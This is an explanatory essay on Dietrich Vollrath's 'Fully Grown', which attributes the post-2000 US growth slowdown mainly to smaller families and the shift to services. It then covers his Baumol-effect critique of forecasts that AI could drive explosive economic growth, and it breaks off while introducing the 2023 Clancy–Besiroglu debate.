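# Dietrich Vollrath's "Fully Grown": slow growth as a sign of success, and its use against forecasts of explosive growth from AI

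## The growth slowdown and the part played by smaller families

*Fully Grown: Why a Stagnant Economy Is a Sign of Success* is a book by Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, about why the American economy grew more slowly after 2000 than in the half century before. Vollrath argues that most of the slowdown resulted from success. People grew richer and chose smaller families, and goods became so cheap that households could spend more of their income on services. The University of Chicago Press dates the book to 2019 but released it in January 2020. In 2023 Vollrath used the book's account of services to argue that artificial intelligence would not make the economy grow many times faster.

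Vollrath measures growth by real GDP per capita, which is the value of a country's yearly output, corrected for inflation and divided by its population. In the United States it grew by an average of 2.25% a year from 1950 to 2000, and 1.00% a year from 2000 to 2016. The difference of 1.25 percentage points compounds, and in a passage quoted in Open Letters Review's *Fully Grown by Dietrich Vollrath*, he puts GDP per capita about 25% below where the old rate would have put it. Strictly, GDP per capita would have been about 25% higher by 2018 at the old rate, so the actual level was about 20% below the trend.

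Growth had already fallen to 1.21% a year in 2000–2008, which suggests that the recession of 2008–09 was not the only cause of the slowdown. The economist John Edwards is not fully persuaded. In *Is this the secret of successful slowing?* (2020), he objects that long averages make the slowdown look like a clean break in 2000 and hide two slumps in demand, in 2000–01 and 2008–09. He also finds "stagnation" too strong a word for an economy whose GDP per head rose 22% between 2000 and 2018, compared with 58% in the previous eighteen years. The 2000–2008 figure only partly addresses his point about the slumps, because that period also begins with a recession.

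### Splitting growth into its parts

Growth accounting splits output growth into the parts due to capital, to labor and skills, and to a remainder. A standard starting point is the equation

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is physical capital (buildings, equipment, software) and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. H is human capital, the work an economy can draw on: the number of workers, their hours, education and experience. A is productivity. Rearranging the equation and dividing by population gives, in growth rates:

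growth of GDP per capita = α/(1−α) × growth of K/Y + growth of H per person + growth of A

Nobody observes A directly. It is whatever growth the other two terms leave unexplained, and economists call this remainder total factor productivity (TFP).

In slides for a webinar about the book, Vollrath (2021) gives figures that fit this version of the equation. The last column below shows the difference between his two periods, and small gaps in the sums come from rounding.

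| Contribution to yearly growth of GDP per capita, in percentage points | 1950–2000 | 2000–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | −0.22 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Human capital | 0.96 | −0.15 | −1.11 |
| – workers as a share of population | 0.45 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| – education | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.39 |
| – experience | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| – hours per week | −0.25 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| Productivity (the remainder) | 1.51 | 1.26 | −0.25 |
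| GDP per capita | 2.25 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

Physical capital has a negative sign because this version counts only capital growth in excess of output growth. A more common version counts all capital growth and gives human capital a weight of 1−α. With α at one third, human capital then accounts for roughly 0.74 percentage points of the slowdown in the same data, physical capital for 0.35 and TFP for 0.17. Human capital is still the largest contributor, but Vollrath's finding that physical capital hardly mattered depends on the version he chose.

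From these figures, and from the research he surveys, Vollrath builds his final list of causes.

| Cause | Points of yearly growth lost | Share of the slowdown | Vollrath's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller families and aging | 0.80 | 64% | Success |
| Shift of spending from goods to services | 0.20 | 16% | Success |
| Less turnover of workers and firms | 0.15 | 12% | "Failures(?)" |
| Less moving between places | 0.10 | 8% | "Failures(?)" |
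| Taxes and regulation, trade, inequality | 0 | 0% | "Failures(?)" |

The two tables do not match line by line. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, describes the 0.80 as the effect of human capital as a whole, including schooling and hours. On the slides, human capital lost 1.11 points, and 0.80 is the change in the share of people who work. The list has no separate line for the 0.39 points lost to slower gains in education. The other three causes add up to 0.45 points, but measured productivity growth fell by only 0.25, so something else must have pushed productivity up. The list gives a fair idea of the causes' relative sizes, but its second decimals are not very reliable.

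### How fewer births came to slow growth

GDP per capita equals output per worker multiplied by the share of the population that works. Family size mainly affects that share, after a long delay.

American women had on average more than three and a half children in the late 1950s and about two by 1980, according to strategy+business' *The upside of slow growth*. A fall like this speeds up growth at first, because with fewer children per adult, a larger share of the population works. In the United States, the baby boomers, the large generation born after the Second World War, were joining the workforce at the same time. In a summary of the book for a London School of Economics blog, Vollrath estimates that these numerous, better-educated workers had raised the growth rate by around 1.25 percentage points in 1990, compared with the years just after the war.

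The boomers had small families, so when they began to retire, the next generation was too small to keep raising the share of the population that was working. The number of old people per person of working age started to rise in the early 2000s.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 500 work and produce $100,000 each, so output per person is $50,000. Output per worker grows by 1.5% a year for ten years, to about $116,000, whether the share of people who work rises or falls. If that share rises by 0.45% a year, as it did in the United States in 1950–2000, the town ends up with 523 workers and output of about $60,700 per person, which is growth of just under 2% a year. If the share falls by 0.35% a year, as it did after 2000, the town ends up with 483 workers and about $56,100 per person, or growth of 1.15% a year.

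Women's employment pushed the working share up further. In the Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review*, the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser repeats Vollrath's figures showing that close to 70 million American women had jobs in 2015, four times as many as in the 1940s, while the number of working men only doubled. The employed share of the population rose from 39% in 1970 to 49% in 2000. Such a rise can happen only once, because women who already work cannot enter the workforce again. After 2000 the share fell slightly.

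Before 2000, each generation of Americans stayed in school longer than the last, and the resulting gain in skills per worker added 0.70 percentage points a year to growth. By then most working-age adults had finished high school. Schooling kept rising, but more slowly, and its contribution fell to 0.31 points.

Shorter hours are also often listed among the causes. Clancy reports that the working week fell from 39 hours in 1965 to 34 in 2017. This held growth down in both periods, but slightly less in the later one, so it cannot explain why growth slowed. Experience also changed little. The boomers' effect on it was unfavorable at first. Vandenbroucke (2018), in *The Baby Boomers and the Productivity Slowdown*, argues that their arrival in the 1970s slowed the growth of human capital per worker, because young workers have little of it. The boom still raised growth by adding workers.

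### What "success" means

Vollrath argues that growth slowed because of things people wanted and would not give up to get the growth back. He does not claim that slow growth is good. He would like the economy to grow faster, and in an interview for The Sun Magazine's *Even Money* he declined to be associated with the "degrowth" movement, which wants rich economies to stop growing or to shrink. He comes closest to praising slow growth when he calls it "the optimal response to massive economic success", a line from the book quoted in The Washington Post's *Let's celebrate slow economic growth* (2020).

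Vollrath asks readers to consider two ways of bringing growth back to 4%. One is to destroy half of all cars, couches, laptops and houses, so that people would quickly shift their spending back to goods. The other is to withdraw contraception and push women out of work in the hope of a new baby boom, then wait twenty years for the children to grow up. He argues that anyone who rejects both options accepts that the causes of the slowdown were worth having.

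The test is fair but limited. Both of its options are terrible, so it doesn't rule out an acceptable measure that would have kept growth higher. Vollrath recommends one such measure, more immigration, especially of skilled workers. He calculates that another 255,000 working-age immigrants a year, an increase of about a third, would let the working-age population grow as fast as the population as a whole. Immigration to the United States has since fallen instead, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that population growth had dropped to about half its earlier pace, in large part for that reason.

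### How much of it did people choose?

Vollrath attributes the fall in births to four changes. Wider access to college delayed marriage, the professions opened to women, rising wages meant that parents gave up more income to spend time raising children, and contraception improved. On this reading, people had fewer children because they had more options.

*Comments on 'Fully Grown'*, on the blog Nintil, predicted that some reviewer would object that people want larger families than they have today. People who make this objection usually point to high rents and the price of childcare. If those costs keep people from having as many children as they want, then smaller families are partly the result of a constraint, and to that extent it is wrong to call them a success.

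Timing limits the force of this objection. A child born in 2000 was sixteen in 2016, so births lost to this century's housing and childcare costs could hardly have reduced the workforce that Vollrath measured. If anything, the missing births raised GDP per capita for a while, because the population included fewer children. The births that matter for 2000–2016 are those of the 1960s and 1970s, when the pill was new and the professions were opening to women. Vollrath's reading is much more secure for those decades than for births since 2000.

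Prosperity may also explain less of the fall in fertility than Vollrath suggests. Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, notes that fertility is lower in Mexico City and Bogotá than in Tokyo and is falling swiftly in most African countries. He also cites Chinese survey data in which the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. Countries evidently do not need American incomes to have small families. This evidence counts against high incomes as the main cause more than against Vollrath's other reasons, because contraception and schooling for women have spread to poorer countries too.

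Edwards makes a more damaging point about people who could work but do not. Between 2000 and 2020 the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points. If it had held steady, the workforce would have been 5% bigger. He attributes some of the fall to a failure to prepare former factory workers for other jobs, and some to recessions that discouraged people from looking. The 5% gap works out to about 0.25% a year over the twenty years. The working share of the population fell by 0.35% a year after 2000, so lower participation below the age of 65 could account for most of that fall. Aging explains part of the lower participation, because people of 60 work less than people of 40 and the boomers were moving toward the top of the age band. Even so, Vollrath's largest "success" includes some lost participation that was not a sign of success.

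The rest of the 0.80 points comes from the end of the earlier rise. Human capital's contribution had already dropped from 0.96 to 0.06 points in 2000–2008, when the oldest boomers were only reaching their early sixties, so most of the decline came before they retired in large numbers.

The starting year affects how much of the slowdown disappears once these one-time gains are removed. Glaeser calculates that GDP per worker grew by 1.38% a year in 1970–2000 and by 1.29% in 2000–2019, which is hardly a slowdown. Vollrath's figures start in 1950, and subtracting the change in the working share leaves growth of about 1.80% a year before 2000 and 1.35% after. Glaeser's comparison leaves out the 1950s and 1960s, when output per worker grew fast.

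International evidence supports the general picture. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, found that output per working-age adult grew slightly more in Japan, a country known for stagnation, than in the United States between 1998 and 2019 (31.9% against 29.5% in total). *Can we sustain progress and convergence in an ageing world*, from the British Academy, reports that GDP per capita in high-income countries grew by 2% a year when the working-age population was expanding and by 0.9% when it was shrinking.

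This accounting assumes that productivity does not depend on the age of the population, which newer work disputes. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026) argues that when young workers are scarce, firms develop and adopt labor-saving technology. Across countries, a birth rate one percentage point lower in 1950 was associated with about 26% higher GDP per worker in 2020, according to the NBER summary *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* A similar pattern held for wages across 722 local labor markets in the United States. If the effect is causal, higher output per worker offsets some of the growth lost to having fewer workers, and 0.80 points overstates the net drag on growth from low fertility.

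In EconoFact's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), by contrast, the economist Melissa Kearney describes research that links an older workforce to fewer startups, and through them to slower productivity growth.

### Firms, movers and the other suspects

That link matters for the 0.15 points that Vollrath attributes to lower turnover. New firms bring new methods and push out old firms that lack them, and workers who change jobs tend to move to more productive ones. Both processes slowed after 2000. Clancy cites a 2018 paper by Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania, who argue that the underlying cause is slower population growth. When there are fewer new workers, existing firms can absorb them all, leaving few for new firms. If that is right, the part of the growth slowdown due to demographics rises to about 0.95 points.

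The 0.10 points for moving are harder to classify. Productivity varies widely between American cities, so growth suffers when people stop moving to the most productive ones. Vollrath (2019), in *Fully Grown*, gives two reasons why they have stopped. People prefer warm places, where cities tend to be less productive, and housing costs keep them out of the productive cities. Where zoning rules caused the high costs, he counts this as a true failure. Clancy reports a more benign explanation from Patrick Coate and Kyle Mangum, who attribute about two thirds of the decline to people becoming attached to cities that were once new. The share of Los Angeles's US-born residents who came from California rose from 20% in 1960 to 71% in 2010.

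Vollrath finds that the more familiar suspects explain next to nothing:

- Tax rates fell just as the slowdown began, and states with high taxes did not grow more slowly than others.
- States and industries with more regulation did not grow more slowly either.
- Inequality rose, but its effects on what people buy and on the schooling of the poor are too small to matter much for growth.
- Trade with China destroyed many jobs in particular places, on a scale far too small to explain the national figures.

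Most surprisingly, rising market power may have increased productivity growth. The average markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 1.18 to 1.67, mainly because buyers moved toward firms that already had high markups, many of them in services, according to the passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's 2019 post *Fully Grown*. A high markup means that customers value a product far above its cost, so moving workers and machines toward such products raises the value of output, which is measured as productivity growth. This shift is one possible source of the upward push on productivity that is missing from Vollrath's accounts.

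Glaeser accepts Vollrath's conclusions on inequality, concentration and trade, but disputes his conclusion on regulation. He thinks lightly regulated industries have used up their best opportunities, and that the remaining ones are in heavily regulated industries such as construction and health care. He sees the declines in new firms and in people relocating as symptoms of the same problem. Comparing past growth rates in more and less regulated industries would not detect this, because his argument is about growth that never took place. Vollrath has the better evidence on regulation, but it is not conclusive.

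A slowdown in technology is harder to rule out. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, conclude that slower TFP growth was the proximate cause of the slowdown in labor productivity that began in the mid-2000s in the United States and large European countries. Labor productivity is a different quantity from the one Vollrath explains, because it excludes any fall in the share of people who work. But the timing still conflicts. Vollrath's slides imply that his remainder grew faster in 2008–2016 (about 1.4% a year) than in 2000–2008 (about 1.1%), while Fernald and colleagues find weakness in those later years.

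### Robert Gordon, and the case of Europe

Reviewers usually contrast Vollrath with Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, whose *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) is the standard pessimistic account. According to Strategy+business, Gordon blames a failure to invent anything comparable to the car and the telephone. His shorter writings are closer to Vollrath than this suggests. In *The turtle's progress* (2014), Gordon attributes the decades of slow growth he forecasts to four "headwinds" (demographics, education, inequality and government debt) rather than to a slowdown in technology. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, he expects output per person to grow by 0.9% a year in the decades after 2007, compared with 2.0% in 1891–2007. Vollrath measures 1.00% for 2000–2016.

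Gordon and Vollrath agree on the rate of growth and on much of the cause. They disagree about inequality, which Gordon counts as a headwind because it holds down the incomes of the bottom 99%, and which Vollrath treats as a problem of distribution that should be tackled whatever its effect on growth. They also disagree about how to judge the outcome. Gordon's long average poses a problem for Vollrath, because if 2% was normal for more than a century, the baby boom and the entry of women into the workforce cannot be the only things that kept growth above 1%.

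In June 2023 Vollrath extended the exercise to Europe in a series of blog posts on human capital and productivity. He reached a similar verdict, subtitling the post on human capital "Demographics have entered the group chat" and the one on productivity "More unintended consequences of things going right". Other research supports the demographic half of his argument. *Demographic Obstacles to European Growth* connects the slowdown in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom since the early 1990s with longer lives and fewer births. The half about services is weaker. *Rewiring Europe* (2026) finds that slow productivity growth is widespread within European industries and that the mix of industries matters less. Australia fits the American pattern even less well than Europe does. Edwards points out that the share of Australians in work has risen to a record, and that growth there slowed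 because investment and productivity slowed.

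## How the shift to services lowers measured growth

The shift of spending from goods to services is second on Vollrath's list of successes. He attributes at most 0.2 percentage points of lost growth to it in the *Baumol's Cost Disease* chapter of *Fully Grown*, no more than a quarter of what he attributes to human capital. The shift matters more than its size suggests because it could keep slowing growth for as long as some industries improve faster than others.

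Manufacturers learn to make more with the same labor, so goods become cheaper relative to services. Households buy somewhat more goods, but not enough to make up for the lower prices, so goods take a smaller share of their spending. The money they save goes to services such as health care, education and restaurants, and workers move there too. Productivity grows more slowly in services, so average growth falls, even though no industry has slowed down. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

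### Air conditioners and horn quintets

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, set out the theory, which he first developed with William Bowen in a study of the performing arts. He distinguished industries by the role of labor in them. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing those hours. In teaching or live music, the work is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor, and an audience would object to attempts to reduce it.

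Baumol's model has two sectors. In the stagnant one, output per hour never changes (Y₁ = aL₁, where L₁ is labor and a is a constant). In the progressive one, output per hour grows at rate r (Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)). Workers can change jobs, so wages are the same in both sectors, and rise at rate r. The labor cost of one unit of output therefore stays constant in the progressive sector, at W/b, where W is the starting wage. In the stagnant sector it is (W/a)e^(rt), which rises without limit.

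What happens next depends on demand. If people always spend the same share of their income on each sector, the stagnant sector's output dwindles relative to the other's. Baumol thought that this was happening to handmade pottery and stately houses. If people instead keep buying the two products in the same proportions, labor drains into the stagnant sector and the economy grows at a rate of

r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

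where K is the number of workers in the stagnant sector for each worker in the progressive sector at the start. With r at 3% and workers evenly divided at first, growth begins at 1.5% a year. It falls to about 0.5% after fifty years and 0.1% after a hundred.

Vollrath illustrates the same case with people who want one hour of yoga for every head of lettuce. At first each takes an hour of work, so twenty hours of work provide ten of each. Then growers learn to produce a head of lettuce in half an hour. People now put 13.3 of the twenty hours into yoga and 6.7 into lettuce, and get 13.3 of each. They have more of both, even though labor has moved out of lettuce growing, the industry that became more productive.

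### The arithmetic of the average

For the whole economy, growth is the sum of each sector's growth multiplied by its expenditure share:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) derive a version for TFP in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, weighting each sector by its share of value added (a sector's output minus the inputs it buys from other sectors).

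Suppose that productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If people spend half their money on each, average growth is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.0%. Once services take 70% of spending, it is 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%. Average growth has fallen by 0.4 percentage points, even though the growth rate in each sector is unchanged. In this example it can never fall below 1%, the rate in services.

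Vollrath calculates that services rose from about 40% of consumer spending in the United States in 1950 to about 70% in 2017. Most of the change came from food, clothing and other nondurable goods, whose share fell from 40% to 20%. The share of durable goods, such as cars and dishwashers, fell from 16% to 11%.

### Prices and incomes

Spending can move toward services because their relative price changes or because people become richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, use a demand equation that separates the two effects. Rearranged for goods (G) and services (S), it gives

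spending on G / spending on S = constant × (P_G/P_S)^(1−σ) × U^((1−σ)(ε_G−ε_S))

P stands for prices and U for the household's standard of living, and each ε measures how strongly demand for a product rises with U. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between the two products when relative prices change.

The price effect depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If goods become 10% cheaper relative to services and σ is 0.5, people buy about 5% more goods relative to services, so relative spending on goods falls by about 5%. If σ is 1, the extra purchases exactly offset the lower price, and spending shares don't change. If σ is 2, relative spending on goods rises by 11%, and as goods keep getting cheaper, the sector with fast productivity growth comes to dominate the economy. Price changes therefore produce the Baumol effect on growth only if goods and services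 are complements, with σ below 1. Yoga and lettuce are the extreme case, in which σ is zero.

The income effect occurs without any change in prices. Someone who spends half of their income on services and receives another $100 will spend more than $50 of it on services. Vollrath relies mainly on this effect. Comin and colleagues support his emphasis. In data from 39 countries, income effects account for over 73% of the movement of workers between sectors that their model predicts. They note that an earlier study by Timo Boppart found income and price effects to be about equally important in the United States. The 73% figure also includes the move out of farming in much poorer countries, so it is an uncertain guide to the American shift since 1950. Whichever effect is larger, the shift slows growth only while productivity grows more slowly in services than in goods.

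### A drag that peaked in the 1980s

Vollrath argues that the shift had been going on for decades, but that only by 2000 were services large enough for the drag on productivity growth to be noticeable. Soft Machines' *The white heat of technology vs the cronut economy*, a critical review of the book, finds little evidence for that timing. More direct evidence against it comes from Duernecker and colleagues, who calculated how fast American TFP would have grown if 63 industries had kept their average shares of 1948–52.

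| Period | TFP growth with the industry shares of 1948–52, % a year | Actual TFP growth, % a year | Drag, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1959–1969 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 1969–1979 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1979–1989 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 1989–1999 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The shift to services lowered growth by an average of 0.26 points a year before 1999 and 0.20 points after. On these figures it cannot explain any of the slowdown after 2000, because the drag was slightly smaller in the period when growth slowed. The same calculation for labor productivity gives a drag of 0.14 points before 1999 and 0.20 after, which would explain about 0.05 points of the slowdown. Vollrath's figure of 0.2 points looks like an upper limit, as his own wording suggests.

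The effect of the shift to services is easier to see over a longer period. CEPR's *Structural change and productivity slowdown* attributes to the shift 0.3 percentage points of a 0.9-point fall in American productivity growth since the Second World War. Much of that came during the slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s, which Vollrath includes in the era of fast growth when he compares the twentieth century with the twenty-first.

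### Preference or restricted supply?

Vollrath calls the shift a success because it began with cheap goods. Americans consume more goods as well as more services than they used to. Clancy adds that people with plenty of possessions gain little from one more, so it makes sense for them to spend the savings from cheaper goods on services, which they value more.

A rising services share of spending is weak evidence for this, however. When σ is below 1, anything that makes services more expensive raises their share, including a shortage that leaves people with fewer of them. Rents count as spending on services, for example, so zoning rules that drive up rents also raise the services share. Vollrath treats such rules as a failure when they stop people from moving to productive cities, but he includes their effect on spending under "success".

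Economists and bloggers disagree about why health care and education are expensive. In *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'*, Vincent (2026) puts the Baumol effect ahead of a popular explanation based on subsidies, regulation and limits on supply. He reasons that schools and hospitals must compete for workers with industries where rising productivity pushes up pay. Alex Tabarrok and Eric Helland made a similar argument in a book on prices in the two sectors. When Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019) challenged their argument, Tabarrok replied that answers about such long trends would never be conclusive.

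Vollrath's price data suggest that the Baumol effect only partly explains why services have become more expensive relative to goods. Between 1980 and the mid-2010s, the price of higher education rose almost twelvefold, that of health care almost fivefold and that of food service threefold, while the prices of clothing and household durables hardly changed. Baumol's theory predicts the gap between services and goods, but not the order among the services. According to Duernecker and colleagues, measured labor productivity since the war has fallen by 0.50% a year in restaurants and bars, but risen by 0.65% in education and by between 0.11% and 0.69% in the main branches of health care. If slow productivity growth were the whole explanation, restaurant prices should have risen most. Restricted supply could account for the difference, but so could higher pay for graduates or smaller subsidies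 to colleges.

Vollrath partly answers this by imagining a reform that gives everyone the same health care for $5,000 less a year. People would spend much of the savings on better schools, day care, holidays or more health care, so the services share might not fall at all. If he is right, removing restrictions would do little to reverse the shift, though people would get more for their money. The high prices would still be a failure, and would affect people unequally. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* asks what can be done when poorer households cannot afford certain services as incomes become more unequal. Those households may end up with less even if people can, on average, afford more of everything.

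### How well do statistics capture services?

Statisticians can count cars, but they struggle to measure the quality of a lesson or an operation. If they miss an improvement in quality, they record a higher price instead of more output. Duernecker and colleagues give the example of expensive restaurants replacing cheap ones. The expensive restaurants employ more people per meal and serve better food. If the data include the extra staff but not the better food, productivity appears to fall.

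An error of this kind matters more as services grow, even if it stays the same size within each sector. Suppose that services in the earlier example really improve by 2% a year, but statisticians record 1%. As the services share rises from 50% to 70%, measured growth falls from 2.0% to 1.6%, but true growth falls only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so half of the measured slowdown comes from the error. Some of Vollrath's 0.2 points could also come from such an error, in which case growth in living standards has slowed less than the statistics suggest.

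Mismeasurement is unlikely to explain the whole productivity slowdown. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in a draft of *Bottlenecks*, point out that statisticians almost certainly also missed growth in the decades after the war, when many new consumer goods appeared. If mismeasurement were the main cause, productivity should have grown faster in industries whose output is easy to measure, but the evidence does not support this. According to a survey by Dezernat Zukunft, most studies cast doubt on the mismeasurement explanation.

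### Could services improve faster?

Vollrath accepts that services can become more productive. A yoga teacher can admit more students, a professor can teach online and a doctor can see patients by video. He expects each of these gains to reach a limit, since a yoga teacher, for example, can correct only so many students' form.

That description fits some services well and others poorly. Duernecker and colleagues divide services into a progressive group, which includes telecommunications, air travel and retailing, and a stagnant group. Since the war, labor productivity has grown by 2.35% a year in the progressive group and 0.33% in the stagnant group, compared with 2.05% in goods. Of 37 service industries, 15 changed groups between the first and second halves of the period, 11 of them from progressive to stagnant.

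In Duernecker and colleagues' model, stagnant and progressive services are substitutes. As stagnant services become more expensive, people replace some of them with progressive ones, so stagnant services do not come to dominate the economy and growth does not fall toward zero. Goods have also shrunk to about a fifth of the economy, so there is little left to shift into services. Duernecker and colleagues therefore expect the shift to reduce growth less in the future than it did in the past.

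Slow industries may also do harm by holding back innovation in the industries they supply. Better software and sensors could not produce a good electric car until batteries improved. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in the published version of *Bottlenecks*, tested this idea on 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007, and added 42 other industries from 1987. They compared each industry's TFP growth over five-year periods with the average TFP growth of its suppliers and with how much that growth varied among them. Where the variance was twice as high, the industry's own TFP growth was about 0.9 percentage points lower over the five years.

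The variance in manufacturing has tripled since the mid-1970s, largely because computers and electronics advanced faster than other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that manufacturing TFP would have grown about twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level. This mechanism differs from the Baumol effect, which changes the weights in the average but leaves each sector's growth alone. Here the sectors' growth rates depend on one another. If this is correct, slow sectors reduce growth by more than the share-weighted formula implies, and the loss is harder to call a success. It would also mean that a breakthrough in a lagging industry could set off rapid growth elsewhere. The three economists call this prediction "perhaps even rash", according to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*.

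The evidence is disputed. Fernald and Piga's *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* (2023) notes that the manufacturing dataset looks very different from other productivity data. When they repeated the analysis with better but less detailed data, uneven innovation among suppliers appeared, if anything, to help growth. Acemoglu and colleagues call their own estimates of the effect's size far from definitive. Their data also end in 2007 and come mostly from factories, so they are little help in judging whether hospitals and schools have held back the rest of the economy since then.

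## How the argument is used against forecasts of explosive growth from AI

Vollrath has used the Baumol effect to argue against forecasts of explosive growth, meaning growth of world output above 30% a year. The effect's drag on growth increases with the gap in productivity growth between fast and slow sectors. In the United States that gap has been about two percentage points a year, and the drag a few tenths of a point. If AI raised productivity by 50% a year in some sectors and by much less in others, the drag would be far larger.

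### The forecast

The threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics ruled out "transformative AI" this century. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined this as AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20–30% a year, about ten times its current rate.

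Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of an explosion. But over a longer period, growth has accelerated. The growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred years to reach 3%. Davidson explains this acceleration with a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again.

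The loop is powerful because any number of people can use the same idea. In the growth accounting equation, doubling capital and human capital doubles output. If the additional people also come up with enough ideas to double productivity, output rises about 3.2-fold (with α at one third) and can support even more people.

Around 1880, families in rich countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output now raised incomes without increasing the population, which broke the loop. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop if it could do any job a person can, because output could then pay for more AI workers.

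| Period | What extra output leads to | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, and so more ideas | Accelerates |
| 1880 to the present | Richer people, but not more of them | Roughly constant |
| If AI can replace human workers | More AI workers, and so more ideas | Accelerates |

In his conclusion, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He estimates a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of over one third that it then leads to explosive growth, and multiplies the two. In an appendix he puts the probability of explosive growth at about 30%. Without such AI he expects growth to slow, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

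### Vollrath's review

Vollrath reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy and accepted much of it. He thought the best argument for explosive growth was that AI could do research. If AI researchers increased by 20% a year, compared with at most 2% for human researchers, productivity might grow about ten times as fast. His main objection was that output would not keep up with productivity, partly because of what people choose to buy.

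His premise is that people want some of each broad kind of product. Two brands of shoe are close substitutes, but shoes and live concerts are complements. As evidence, he cites manufacturing's shrinking share of the economy, since people who could afford ten refrigerators buy one and take a vacation. This is good evidence about goods and services as a whole, but it is weaker within services, where the work of Duernecker and colleagues suggests that people replace some stagnant services with progressive ones.

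Vollrath then argues that AI will improve some products faster than others. He calls the assumption that it could innovate equally across every product in existence "truly unbelievable". That is hard to dispute, but explosive growth requires only that, among the products people still spend heavily on, those that improve slowest do so by 30% a year or more.

Spending then shifts to the slower products, and by the share-weighted formula average growth falls toward the rate of the slowest.

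In Vollrath's example, productivity grows by 50% a year in product A and 10% in product B. He gives no spending shares or value for σ. Suppose people initially spend equally on both and σ is 0.5. Each year A becomes about 27% cheaper relative to B, and spending on A falls by about 14% relative to spending on B.

| Years from the start | A's share of spending | Average growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
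| 0 | 50% | 30 |
| 5 | 32% | 23 |
| 10 | 17% | 17 |
| 20 | 4% | 12 |
| 30 | 1% | 10 |

Growth starts at the explosive threshold and immediately falls below it. But it never drops below 10%, which is more than three times the current growth rate of world output. Over the first twenty years, output per unit of input rises about 25-fold. In Vollrath's more extreme example, A improves by 100% a year and B does not improve. Under the same assumptions, average growth falls from 50% to 3% in ten years and then toward zero.

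The result therefore depends almost entirely on the slowest sector. Vollrath says that if every product improved by at least 20% a year, growth would tend toward the slowest of those rates. He is pessimistic because he doubts that AI can do much to improve particular services, such as a massage, a restaurant meal or an exercise class, and he does not want dinner with his wife to become more efficient. He also predicts that people will turn to traditionally made goods and services whose inefficiency is a selling point, though he calls this pure speculation.

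Open Philanthropy asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace humans in all tasks. He put the probability at about 0% for output and perhaps 20% for productivity. Elsewhere in the review and in the emails that followed it, however, he made several concessions:

- Most people in the world are poor by American standards, so it could take a long time before they have all the goods they want. Davidson put average world income at about a sixth of the American level.
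- Entirely new products could attract spending and keep growth high for a while.
- Countries in an arms race might spend more on weapons as weapons became cheaper.
- People may never have as much health as they want, which would justify building huge numbers of AI systems for medical research.

Vollrath was sure that the drag would eventually stop productivity from rising, but he thought it might not do so until productivity reached 100 or 1,000 times today's level. At 30% growth a year, productivity would rise 100-fold in about 18 years and 1,000-fold in about 26. If productivity can rise that far before demand stops it, demand alone cannot justify a 0% probability of explosive growth. The drag would also have to build up early, as it does in the table, or progress would have to be slow for some other reason.

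He also thought that forecasts should start from the growth of 1–4% a year seen since about 1850, and that the burden was on anyone predicting 30% to explain what would change. He gave the example of his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds by the age of 18. Davidson replied that he had meant to compare the steady recent trend with the accelerating longer one, without treating either as the default.

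### Using better ideas to work less and farm less

Vollrath returned to the subject after Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the research group Epoch, debated in *The Great Inflection?* (2023) whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would lead to explosive growth. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or roughly 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu thought it was 65% likely if such AI arrived, while Clancy put the probability at 10–20%.

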